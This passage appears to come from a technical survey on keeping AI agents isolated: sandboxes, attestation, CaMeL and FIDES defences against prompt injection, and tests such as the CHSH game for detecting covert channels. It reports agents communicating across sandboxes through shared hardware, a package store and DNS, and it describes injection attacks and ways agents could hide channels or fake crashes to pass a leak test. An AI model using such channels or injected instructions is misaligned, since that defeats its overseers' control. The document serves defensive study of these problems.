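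In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) tested five products with their default settings on one Linux server. They ran the same data-analysis script in each product and counted how many kinds of request reached the host's kernel. The count was 62 for the container, 41 for gVisor, and between 8 and 25 for the three microVMs. Fewer kinds of request generally mean that untrusted code can reach less of the host's kernel.

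The product mattered as well as the type of isolation. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also checked 14 kernel features that past attacks had used. Five were reachable from gVisor and 11 from the container, while the microVMs ranged from 7 to 12. Products also differ in how quickly they adopt security fixes, and one microVM product had not updated its default engine for 399 days.

This comparison covers code that escapes from a sandbox to the host, but not hardware timing channels or separation between customers. A good result therefore does not show that two microVMs on one machine are isolated from each other. In October 2026, OpenAI reported in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that agents in separate virtual machines had communicated through shared processor hardware when asked to.

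| Arrangement | What two agents still share | What their separation depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Containers on one machine | The kernel, the processor, memory hardware and outside services | The whole Linux kernel and its settings |
| MicroVMs on one machine | The host's software, the processor, memory hardware and outside services | The virtual-machine software and the part of the host's kernel it uses |
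| seL4 partitions on one core | The kernel, the processor and memory hardware | The proof's assumptions and, for timing, time protection |
| Separate machines | The network and outside services | The design of every service that both can reach |

Putting agents on separate machines removes the shared kernel and processor, but a timing channel can remain even over long distances. In another experiment, Cock and colleagues timed replies from a server in Sydney to a computer 12,000 kilometres away in Oregon. Using a single reply time, they could correctly identify, in about 63 percent of cases, which of two encrypted messages the server had processed, compared with 50 percent by guessing. If agent B can contact a service whose speed depends on agent A's data, B may learn something about that data, even from far away.

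An operator with a large pool of servers can separate two reviewers, A and B, without giving every agent its own machine, by placing them on different servers and filling the remaining space with agents on unrelated tasks. This leaves only the risk that another agent relays messages between them. Evaluations are harder because all the runs of one task have to be separate. A thousand simultaneous runs would need a thousand servers, or the evaluator would have to run smaller batches and clear or restart each server in between.

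### Remote attestation

A proof or a security test applies to a particular version of a system. Remote attestation lets a customer who cannot inspect the server check that it runs that version. It usually relies on a security chip that holds a secret signing key, and the chip's manufacturer certifies the matching public key.

When the server starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it. The chip combines these hashes in a register:

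r(i) = hash(r(i − 1), hash of component i)

vLLM links the hashes of prompt blocks in a similar way. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so the final value depends on every component and on their order. The customer then sends the server a random number. The chip signs this number together with the register's value, and the customer checks the signature and compares the value with the one for the approved system. The random number prevents the server from sending an old answer. Some processors from Intel and AMD can do the same for a single virtual machine, so the customer doesn't have to trust the software of the cloud company that hosts it.

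If the check succeeds, the customer knows which software the machine loaded. This can connect the seL4 proof to a real server, but only if the hashes also cover the first program and its settings, which determine the access policy. The same kernel with a different policy may let the agents communicate freely.

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is free of leaks. An approved program's hash stays the same when somebody discovers a flaw in it, or when an attacker takes it over while it is running. OpenAI could have attested every container and the package store in May 2026, and all of them could have passed while agents were leaving each other notes. Customers also cannot normally learn from attestation which other virtual machines share the processor, or what data a shared service has kept from earlier runs.

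### Whether sandboxing is enough

Abhishek Bhardwaj, who worked on OpenAI's sandboxes, argued in a 2026 conference talk that microVMs are clearly better than containers or gVisor for running agents' code. But The Stack points out that the weakness in OpenAI's environment was in a neglected bridge across the sandbox's boundary.

In the blog post *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) criticizes both OpenAI's sandbox and the people who ran it. When OpenAI rebuilt the package store in July, it left a flaw in the server's Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. Green notes that Anthropic has found similar incidents, and suspects that the known cases may be a small part of the total. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the service that looks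 up website addresses. Like the package store, DNS was a supporting service that the agent could use.

The strongest reply is that no single barrier has to be perfect, because an agent that gets past one defence may still fail at the next or set off an alarm. GitLab (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that agents remain limited by the privileges they can obtain and the systems they can reach, and concludes that existing security controls still work but operators must choose much more carefully what agents may reach. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* recommends combining microVMs with networks that block everything by default, passwords stored outside the sandbox, monitoring, and disposable sandboxes.

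This argument is convincing for attacks such as the one on Hugging Face, which took many steps, any of which a further defence might have stopped. It is weaker for separation, because an agent needs only one open channel to pass on information, and a defence against one channel may do nothing about another. Suppose two agents could exchange a million bits per second through a shared store and 25 bits per second through the processor's caches. Closing the store would cut the leak by a factor of 40,000, which is well worth doing, but the agents could still communicate at the lower rate. Stricter network rules would not reduce that rate, but moving one agent to another machine would close the cache channel.

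## Keeping untrusted text away from a planning model: CaMeL and FIDES

Putting agents on separate machines does not protect a model from text in its prompt. An assistant that handles a user's email reads both the user's instructions and messages from strangers. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in an email, web page or document, and a model that was only meant to read the text follows them. The instructions might tell the assistant to forward private files to an outsider.

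### Why telling a model to ignore text is not separation

The simplest defence is a line in the prompt that tells the model to treat emails as data and ignore any instructions in them. But the model still observes the email and computes its output from its whole context, in which this line is only one input. Nothing outside the model stops the email from changing what it does next. Pirch and colleagues point out that agents' written security rules have this weakness, because text that arrives later can override them.

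Developers can also train a model to resist injected instructions, which makes attacks succeed less often but does not rule them out. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested SecAlign, a defence of this kind, and found that 32.5 percent of attacks still succeeded. None succeeded when separate components did the reading and the planning. Testing cannot rule out successful attacks either. A model that resists 100 randomly chosen attacks could still have a true failure rate of about 3 percent, and real attackers do not choose their texts at random.

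### A planner and a reader

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A privileged model, the planner, takes the user's request and decides which tools to use. A quarantined model, the reader, processes untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them. If the user wants a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email, stores it under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the planner only the name. The planner can then have the reader summarise $VAR1 and have the controller display the result, without seeing the email or the summary. The planner and the reader can be copies of the same model, because the protection comes from their different inputs.

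Willison allowed one exception, for when the reader only sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the planner. He called the whole solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and worse to use, and because a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner would undo its protection.

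The split also leaves a gap that Willison had not noticed. An attacker who controls the text can change a value that the plan uses, even though they cannot add a step to the plan. For example, the planner may decide to send a document to the address in $VAR2, which the reader took from text that the attacker may have written.

### One request through CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind identified this gap and built CaMeL to close it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with one of their examples. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

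The planner turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. In simplified form, it might be:

    notes    = find_notes("latest meeting")
    address  = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes, type=Email)
    title    = ask_reader("document Bob asked for", notes, type=Text)
    document = fetch_file(title)
    send_email(to=address, attachment=document)

The planner writes the whole program before anything opens the notes. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs it line by line. For the second and third lines, the interpreter gives the notes to the reader, which returns an address and a title but cannot call tools.

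CaMeL's interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes them as recording where a value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their origins, so the interpreter treats the address taken from the notes as untrusted.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that takes the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy for sending email might require that the user already trusts the recipient and that the recipient is allowed to read the attachment. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user to approve it.

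Suppose somebody has added a line to the notes telling any AI that reads them to give a different address for Bob. If the reader obeys, the program's five lines stay the same, but the address is unfamiliar, so the policy blocks the email or requires the user's approval. If the line names a different document instead, the policy stops the email only if Bob isn't allowed to read that document. Otherwise Bob receives the wrong file, because CaMeL does not ensure that the reader's answers are correct.

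The planner writes its first program from a prompt that contains only the user's request, its standing instructions and the tool descriptions. It does not receive the notes, the address, the title or the document later either, because the reader's answers go to the interpreter. In the probabilistic definition of separation, the notes are the secret input S, the planner's prompt is the observation O, and the request and tool descriptions are the allowed common inputs C. Once C is fixed, O is the same whatever the notes contain.

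This guarantee has two exceptions. If the program fails, CaMeL removes untrusted content from the error message and passes the rest to the planner, which writes a new program. If the user pastes a stranger's text into the request, the planner reads that text directly, because CaMeL treats the whole request as trusted.

### Labels and restricted answers in FIDES

CaMeL's planner has to plan for every situation in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that calls the planner again after each step so it can respond to what has happened. This requires closer control over what reaches the planner between steps.

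Each piece of data in FIDES has an integrity label, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people allowed to read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who could read both may read it. Suppose Ann, Bea and Cy may read a trusted document, and Bea, Cy and Dee may read an untrusted email. Text that draws on both has the label

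(T, {Ann, Bea, Cy}) ⊔ (U, {Bea, Cy, Dee}) = (U, {Bea, Cy})

where ⊔, called a join, gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

The planner's conversation also has a label, which FIDES compares with a tool result's label before adding the result to the conversation. If the result would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. It can do this for each field separately, so the planner might see an email's date but not its subject line. FIDES enforces two main rules. The planner may take a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only while its conversation is trusted, and it may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

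Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what is in the hidden text. Suppose a user asks the assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES hides the emails in variables and lets the planner send a question to a reader whose output the software restricts to "yes" or "no". If the planner receives a "yes", it has the reader extract the date and participants into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading its contents.

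The planner has learned one bit about the emails. FIDES includes the type of an answer in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer but reject untrusted free text. A choice among three tasks carries at most about 1.6 bits, and a planner that asks 20 yes-or-no questions can learn 20 bits. An attacker who wrote one of the emails can still control the answer and the event's contents, but would find it very hard to fit a new instruction into one bit.

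### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and a set of prompt injections. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on it with GPT-4o, averaging over five runs. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without attacks.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
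| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

In the attack tests, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and none against either agent with policy checks, once the researchers had removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. When they switched off FIDES's checks, 21 succeeded. The policy checks therefore stop the attacks, and hiding data in variables lets the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise block. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

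The result of zero successful attacks depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a company setting up a real assistant would not have that information. They also left the restricted yes-or-no answers out of these runs because most of the tasks did not need them. They did not measure FIDES's overhead, but note that each question to the reader adds a step, which takes more time and tokens.

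*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67 percent for CaMeL. Later reruns by other groups were less favourable. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded but that CaMeL completed only 30 percent of tasks and used 6.09 million tokens, compared with 0.82 million for an unprotected agent. *DRIFT* (2025), using the small model GPT-4o-mini, also found that CaMeL used about seven times as many tokens. It gives the same 0.82 million figure for the unprotected agent, so the two measurements may not be independent. With the larger GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed only 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens on the median task. The choice of model probably explains part of the difference, since a weaker model is more likely to write programs that fail and have to be rewritten.

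Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. With the checks on, no attack succeeded in the runs that finished. They also sorted the benchmark's 144 pairs of task and attack. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool that no sensible plan for the task would contain, so keeping untrusted text away from the planner is normally enough. In the other 47, the plan already contains the step the attacker wants, such as a payment, and only the policy checks can stop the attack.

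Their own agent, Randori, completed 36 of the 48 runs with its checks always on. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to pay a bill as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file. No labelling scheme can distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one if the user has authorised the agent to follow whatever the file contains. To complete tasks that depend on a file's contents, Randori lets the planner declare in advance that it will trust a particular untrusted value. When the researchers removed this option, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

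### What still crosses

CaMeL and FIDES both let some information through, either to the planner or to outsiders who can see what the agent does.

| What crosses | Who can observe it | How much it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a step failed | The planner, when it has to write a new program | At least one bit per attempt |
| How many times a loop ran | Anyone who can count the requests | About 7 bits for a count from 0 to 99 |
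| How long a step took | Anyone who can time the requests | Depends on the noise |
| A value that the user approves | Whoever receives it | The whole value |

Information from untrusted text gets back to CaMeL's planner mainly through failures. If a secret or an attacker's text determines whether a program fails, the next program depends on it. Removing untrusted text from the error message reduces the information the planner receives but cannot hide that an error occurred. Garby and colleagues say that leaking this one bit would be tolerable, since most systems of this type allow it. But CaMeL's retry loop runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels, so repeated attempts can leak a secret one bit at a time.

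They also found a flaw in how CaMeL updates labels. When a program branches on secret data, CaMeL updates the labels of values that change on the path taken, but not of values that would have changed on the other path. An unchanged value can therefore reveal the secret while still labeled public.

Garby and colleagues' own system tracks labels through the retry loop as well, and they used the proof assistant Lean to prove a form of noninterference for it. The theorem allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes but otherwise not what a public observer sees. It also limits the damage. Let d₁ and d₂ be the probabilities that the program fails to finish with two different secrets, and p₁(q) and p₂(q) the probabilities that an observer sees result q. Then

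½ Σ |p₁(q) − p₂(q)| ≤ (d₁ + d₂)/2

where the sum covers every result q. If the program fails to finish 2 percent of the time with one secret and 4 percent with the other, the two sets of results differ by at most 3 percentage points on this measure.

Another remedy is to find the errors before the program touches real data. Randori rehearses its program in an artificial setting and rewrites it there until it works. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT converts the program into a diagram of its possible steps and checks every path against the policies before any tool runs. In both systems, the errors that lead to a rewrite occur before the untrusted text arrives, so they can't reveal anything about it. CaMeLoT's check must assume that loops can run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. It also leaves rules that depend on actual values to CaMeL.

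Loops and delays mostly leak information to people outside the system. If a program looks up a web page for each person named in a confidential file, the website's owner can count the names. The time between requests may also depend on how much text the reader had to process, even if the hardware has no timing channel. Tallam and Miller suggest capping loops, combining requests, and padding sensitive steps to a fixed length. Costa and colleagues acknowledge similar limits in FIDES. They prove explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. It covers data that the agent copies from one place to another, but not what somebody could infer from the order of its tool calls. Their model does not cover timing. They argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could hardly use any tool with publicly visible effects.

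A user's approval can let through far more than a few bits. CaMeL asks the user when a policy doesn't settle a case, and somebody who has approved 50 harmless emails may approve the next one without reading the address. Debenedetti and colleagues list this "user fatigue" as a limitation, along with the work of writing and maintaining the policies. Tallam and Miller would ask for approval only for riskier actions. That should make users less likely to approve without reading, but somebody then has to judge correctly which actions are risky.

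### A fixed plan can still take different actions

Even if untrusted text never reaches the planner, it can influence which parts of the plan run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Because the planner cannot see the screen, it must write a branch for every situation it can foresee. Plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four in AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of the strongest unrestricted ones. An attacker could not add a branch but could sometimes choose which one ran. For example, an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice could make the agent take the branch for closing cookie notices and click on the advertisement.

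In one of Garby and colleagues' CaMeL runs, the task was to read a file and follow its instructions. With the policy checks off, the planner wrote a program that read each instruction and had a branch for every available tool. The program's code did not depend on the file's contents, but the file's instructions could then direct the agent almost as freely as if the planner had read them.

### The replay check

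A tester can check the split by repeating one request with different untrusted text. The tester keeps the model version the same, along with everything the planner is allowed to receive, including the tool descriptions and the date. For the request about Bob's document, the tester might prepare ordinary notes, notes with another address, notes with a planted instruction, empty notes, and notes that make a step fail. The tester then saves the exact text of every call to the planner, the plan, and every action with its arguments for each version, and compares the records.

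| What differs between replays | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The planner's first input | Untrusted text, or something derived from it, reaches the planner |
| Only a later input to the planner | An error message, a count or a restricted answer has crossed |
| The plan, although the planner's inputs match | Random sampling, or an input that the log leaves out |
| Only the actions or their arguments | Untrusted text is choosing branches or values within a fixed plan |

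The planner's inputs are the most useful part to compare, because they should match exactly and comparing them needs no statistics. Plans can differ by chance even when the inputs are identical. To avoid this, the tester can save the planner's reply to each input and reuse it whenever that input recurs, so that any remaining difference comes from the untrusted text or from another component. If the reader also samples its answers, the tester needs to save and reuse those too.

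FIDES needs a more careful comparison because its planner is meant to receive some information, such as a yes-or-no answer about a set of emails. Two sets of emails that lead to the same answer should give the planner identical inputs. But the planner may also receive a separate variable for each email, so adding an email can change its input even though the text stays hidden. The tester has to decide beforehand whether the number of emails is an allowed common input.

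Like the cache audits, the check needs a positive control, a deliberate leak that it should detect, such as one line of the notes copied into the planner's prompt. The check covers only the texts the tester tried, so these should include malformed files and other texts that trigger rarely used paths in the system.

Researchers have used similar comparisons for other purposes. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) states the underlying requirement that altering parts of the untrusted data that are irrelevant to the task should not change an agent's decisions. *AttriGuard* (2026) uses the comparison as a defence by rerunning the agent in the background and having a language model judge whether the original action resembles one from the reruns. That judgement is less reliable than an exact match, but an ordinary agent reads untrusted text itself, so it has no fixed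 input to match.

Comparing plans alone would miss some leaks of private data. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses EchoLeak, an attack that puts private data in the address of an image, so the data leaks when the agent requests the image. The agent requests an image in every run, so the plans match and only the address differs. To catch this leak, a tester has to keep the email fixed, change the private data and compare the arguments of each request.

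In a system with several agents, the check has to cover every planner. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL without policies. One agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a coordinator passed work between them. The researchers ran the same request with and without a malicious instruction in the database. The coordinator's and database agent's programs were identical in both cases, but with the malicious instruction, the messaging agent's program gained a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The coordinator had inserted a summary of the database into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the request as trusted user input.

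On a benchmark with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL. Untrusted text could still reach a planner through messages from other agents, but few of the benchmark's attacks used this route. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed it by making agents send instructions and untrusted data separately, so that the receiving planner sees only the instructions. No attacks then succeeded. The agents completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

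## Interactive proofs that need provers kept apart

Some cryptographic protocols are secure only if the provers are kept apart. A verifier with little computing power questions two powerful, untrusted provers and compares their answers. The provers may agree on any plan beforehand, so a common cause such as identical training does not weaken the guarantee. But if one prover learns what the verifier is asking the other, the two may be able to convince the verifier of something false.

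### Two suspects in separate rooms

In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true by answering questions, some of which the verifier picks at random. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, added a second prover. They compare the two provers to suspects who have carefully prepared a joint alibi. The interrogator questions them in separate rooms and checks their answers against each other. The suspects cannot foresee random questions or find out what the interrogator has asked in the other room.

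Before the questioning starts, the provers may agree on any strategy and share a list of random numbers. After that, they may not send each other messages or see any message between the verifier and the other prover. In the probabilistic definition of separation, the secret input S is prover 1's questions, and O is whatever prover 2 observes. The allowed common inputs C are the statement, the strategy, the random numbers and prover 2's own questions, which the verifier may choose to match prover 1's.

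One of the paper's building blocks shows why this rule matters. The provers must commit to a secret bit m so that the verifier cannot read it yet and the provers cannot change it later. They share a random number r (0, 1 or 2), and all sums are remainders after division by 3.

    1. The verifier sends prover 1 a random bit c.
    2. Prover 1 returns m + r if c is 0, or m − r if c is 1.
    3. To reveal m, prover 2 sends the verifier r.

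The verifier cannot work out m after step 2 because r is random. To change m from 0 to 1 afterwards, prover 2 would have to send r − 1 if c was 0 and r + 1 if c was 1. Prover 2 has not seen c, so it chooses correctly half the time. If the provers must commit to the same bit 20 times, their chance of changing it falls to about one in a million. But if prover 1 can tell prover 2 the 20 values of c, they can change the bit every time.

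Each leaked bit at most doubles the provers' chance of cheating successfully, because separated provers could have guessed that bit and been right half the time. With 20 commitments, five leaked bits still leave them a chance of only about one in 33,000. The same reasoning applies to any protocol of this kind, so a designer can decide how many bits may leak and add enough repetitions to compensate.

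A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With a single prover, such proofs generally rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nobody has proved that these exist. To avoid this assumption, Ben-Or and colleagues relied on physically separating the provers. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent reason to prefer proofs without such assumptions, which is that AI increasingly threatens the assumptions. For example, in October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, with a computer-checked proof.

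### What the second prover adds

Ben-Or and colleagues left open whether two provers could prove more than a single prover can. Within a few years, complexity theorists worked out exactly what each arrangement can prove. A single prover can convince a verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Two separated provers can do so for any problem in NEXP, where writing down a solution may take exponentially many steps. Theorists write these results as IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is larger.

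A solution to a NEXP problem described in 300 bits could have 2³⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The verifier can ask about only a few of them, so a single prover could invent each entry to fit the questions so far. With two provers, the verifier can ask the first for several entries and the second for one of these, chosen at random. The second prover doesn't know the other questions, so its answers to all possible questions form one fixed solution. If the first prover departs from that solution, the verifier may detect a mismatch.

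Provers that can communicate freely are in effect a single prover. The second can ask the first what it said and repeat it, so their answers always match and the verifier learns nothing by comparing them.

### The CHSH game

The CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, is a very small test of the same kind. A referee sends player A a random bit x and player B a random bit y. Each player replies with a bit, without knowing which bit the other received.

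| A's question x | B's question y | The players win if their answers are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Equal |
| 0 | 1 | Equal |
| 1 | 0 | Equal |
| 1 | 1 | Different |

Separated players with a shared plan can win at most 75 percent of rounds on average. A plan fixes A's answers to the two possible questions, a₀ and a₁, and B's answers, b₀ and b₁. To win in all four cases, the players would need

a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁.

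The first three conditions make all four answers equal, which contradicts the last. Every plan therefore loses in at least one of the four cases, and since the cases are equally likely, no plan wins more than three quarters of the time. Choosing among plans at random does not help, because the average of several plans cannot be better than the best one. Two players who always answer 0 reach this limit.

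Players who share entangled quantum particles can do better. Each measures one particle of a pair at an angle that depends on the question. With the best choice of angles, they win with probability cos²(22.5°), or about 85.4 percent, in each of the four cases. Entanglement correlates their answers more strongly than any shared plan could, though it does not let them send messages. Agents on ordinary computers have no entangled particles, so their limit is 75 percent.

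If the players can communicate, they can win every round. A tells B its question, x, and answers 0. B answers 1 if both questions are 1, and 0 otherwise.

### Using the game to detect a leak

To test whether two agents are separate, a tester can explain the rules to both, let them agree on a plan, and then separate them and play many rounds with fresh random questions. If no information about either question reaches the other agent in time, their chance of winning each round is at most 75 percent, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the probability of a much higher score over n rounds:

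P(share of rounds won ≥ 0.75 + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

For 800 wins in 1,000 rounds, t is 0.05 and the bound is exp(−5), or about 0.7 percent. Hoeffding's bound overstates the probability here. Agents that win exactly 75 percent of rounds on average would win 800 or more only about 0.01 percent of the time, so such a score is strong evidence of a leak.

The CHSH game can reveal a leak between agents even if the tester doesn't know what channel they used. The tester scores only their answers, so the information can arrive as a file name, a delay or a code that the agents invented. By contrast, a canary, a random string placed in one agent's input, reveals a leak only if the tester recognises it in the other's input.

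The game can detect small leaks too, if the agents make good use of them. Suppose B receives 0.01 bits about A's question in each round, the amount the specification for the two code reviewers allowed per review. The agents can then win at most about 78 percent of rounds. If they win at that rate, a test with a 1 percent risk of a false alarm would need about 2,100 rounds to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the leak.

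A score at or below the limit does not show that the agents are separated. Two agents that always answer 0 win about 75 percent of rounds even if they share a message board. They may not have noticed the board, may not have understood the game, or may be keeping the channel secret. As a positive control, the tester can give the agents an open channel for some rounds. If they don't win nearly all of these, the main test probably could not have revealed a leak either. This control does not help with agents that deliberately hide a channel.

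The tester also has to count every round, including abandoned ones. Suppose two fully separated agents always answer 0, and A pretends to crash in a third of the rounds in which its question is 1. In 1,200 rounds, A receives a 1 about 600 times and abandons 200 of these. The agents win all 600 rounds in which A's question is 0 and half of the remaining 400. If the tester discards the abandoned rounds, the agents have won 800 of 1,000, or 80 percent, without any leak. If the tester counts abandoned rounds as losses, they have won only 67 percent. Innocent crashes and timeouts then also lower the win rate, which makes a small leak harder to detect, but they cannot cause a false alarm.

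The questions must be unpredictable. If both agents can read the random seed and compute the questions from it, they can win every round without exchanging anything.

### Separation by distance

A tester can rule out every channel between separated provers for a very short time, because nothing travels faster than light. In *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs*, Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues (2020) placed two verifiers 60 metres apart, each with a prover beside it. Light takes 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to cover that distance. The verifiers sent their questions at the same moment and received every answer within 192 nanoseconds, so no answer could depend on the question at the other end.

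The provers had to show that they could colour a network of 588 points and 1,097 lines with three colours so that no line joined two points of the same colour. Such a colouring can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check. To keep theirs secret, the provers numbered the colours 0, 1 and 2 and split each point's colour into two random-looking labels that added up to it, again using remainders after division by 3. They used new labels in every round.

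In each round, each verifier named a line to its prover and asked for either the first or the second labels of the line's two endpoints. When the verifiers named the same line but asked for different labels, they could add the two provers' answers to get the endpoints' colours and check that they differed. When they asked for the same label of a point shared by their lines, the answers had to match. A prover could not tell which check was under way.

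The verifiers played about half a million rounds in about one second. If no valid colouring existed, provers that shared a plan but could not communicate would pass with probability at most e⁻¹⁰⁰. If they could communicate, they would pass easily. The second prover would copy the first's labels when the labels had to match, and otherwise choose labels that made the colours differ.

The verifiers need to know only their own positions and when they sent each question and received each answer. They don't have to inspect the provers' hardware or software, or even know where the provers are. The seL4 proof, by contrast, depends on assumptions about the processor, and a search for shared files depends on knowing where to look. But timing guarantees that the provers can't communicate only between a question and its answer. Between rounds, they can discuss everything that has happened so far.

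The time measurements therefore have to be accurate. At 60 metres, the slowest round left a margin of eight nanoseconds, in which light travels 2.4 metres. In a second experiment, with the verifiers 390 metres apart, replies took 840 of the available 1,300 nanoseconds.

Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security*, point out that the earlier experiment's security proof covered only provers without entangled particles, and that its compensation for equipment delays might let a prover cheat by manipulating its timing. They ran a different protocol over 300 metres without this compensation. Their longest interval was 880 nanoseconds, or 940 after allowing for clock errors, which was within the limit of 1,000. They completed about 220,000 rounds in 0.22 seconds, and used a version of the CHSH game to prove that even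 entangled provers could not cheat.

These provers could reply so quickly because they only looked up stored numbers and did simple arithmetic. In the 60-metre experiment, the calculation took eight nanoseconds. AI models take far longer to reply, and the required distance between provers grows with the reply time.

| Time allowed for a reply | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| 200 nanoseconds | 60 metres |
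| 1 millisecond | 300 kilometres |
| 42 milliseconds | 12,600 kilometres, roughly the Earth's diameter |
| 1 second | 300,000 kilometres, more than three-quarters of the way to the Moon |
| 10 minutes | 180 million kilometres, farther than the Sun |

A small model on fast hardware might manage a one-word answer within 42 milliseconds, the time light would take to travel the Earth's diameter, but no two places on Earth are far enough apart for a model that takes a second. For a ten-minute code review, the reviewers would have to be farther apart than the Earth and the Sun. Distance is therefore not a practical way to separate AI agents, so evaluators have to rely on controlling the machines that run them.

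### Restoring a saved copy

Unlike an interrogator, an evaluator who runs the model can return it to an earlier state. Guan and colleagues propose saving a prover's complete state, asking a question, and restoring the saved state before asking the next. The restored model cannot remember the first question, so it behaves like a second prover in another room. They call this a rewindable interactive proof and show that it can prove everything a proof with several provers can.

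Rewinding can also reduce the number of repetitions needed to detect false statements. Suppose a proof uses 100 questions and, with rewinding, its verifier accepts a false statement at most one time in three. In Guan and colleagues' conversion to two provers, the second prover answers only one of the 100 questions, so the verifier may miss most inconsistencies. The guaranteed chance of rejecting a false statement then falls from 67 percent to 0.67 percent. To bring the chance of accepting a false statement below 1 percent, the verifier needs five repetitions with rewinding but about 690 with two provers.

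This research is part of scalable oversight, which looks for ways that people or weaker models can check the work of stronger models. The classical theorems about provers do not cover this directly, because they assume a computation that the verifier can describe completely. An AI's task may depend on human judgement or the contents of the web, which theorists treat as an oracle, a source one can query but not inspect. In general, no efficient proof exists for computations that use an oracle.

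Guan and colleagues avoid this obstacle by requiring the result to stay the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. If that fraction is 1 percent, the verifier checks 180 randomly chosen answers in each run. The result can be false only if more than 1 percent of the answers are wrong, and the chance that 180 checks miss all of the wrong answers is at most one in six. In an experiment with an image classifier as the oracle, the verifier needed about 76 queries, while repeating the largest computation would have taken 67 million.

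The guarantee fails if the prover can use external storage that the verifier does not rewind. An agent with access to a package store could save the first question there and read it after the evaluator restored the agent's earlier state. Restoring a virtual machine resets its memory and disk but not a store on another server. OpenAI's evaluations had this weakness because messages in the shared package store outlasted the containers of the agents that wrote them.

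### Cross-examination in AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI models to debate each other in front of a human judge. The hope is that a model will find it easier to expose a false argument than to defend one. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) reported that when people acted as the debaters, dishonest debaters often won by using an ambiguous phrase and later choosing whichever meaning suited them.

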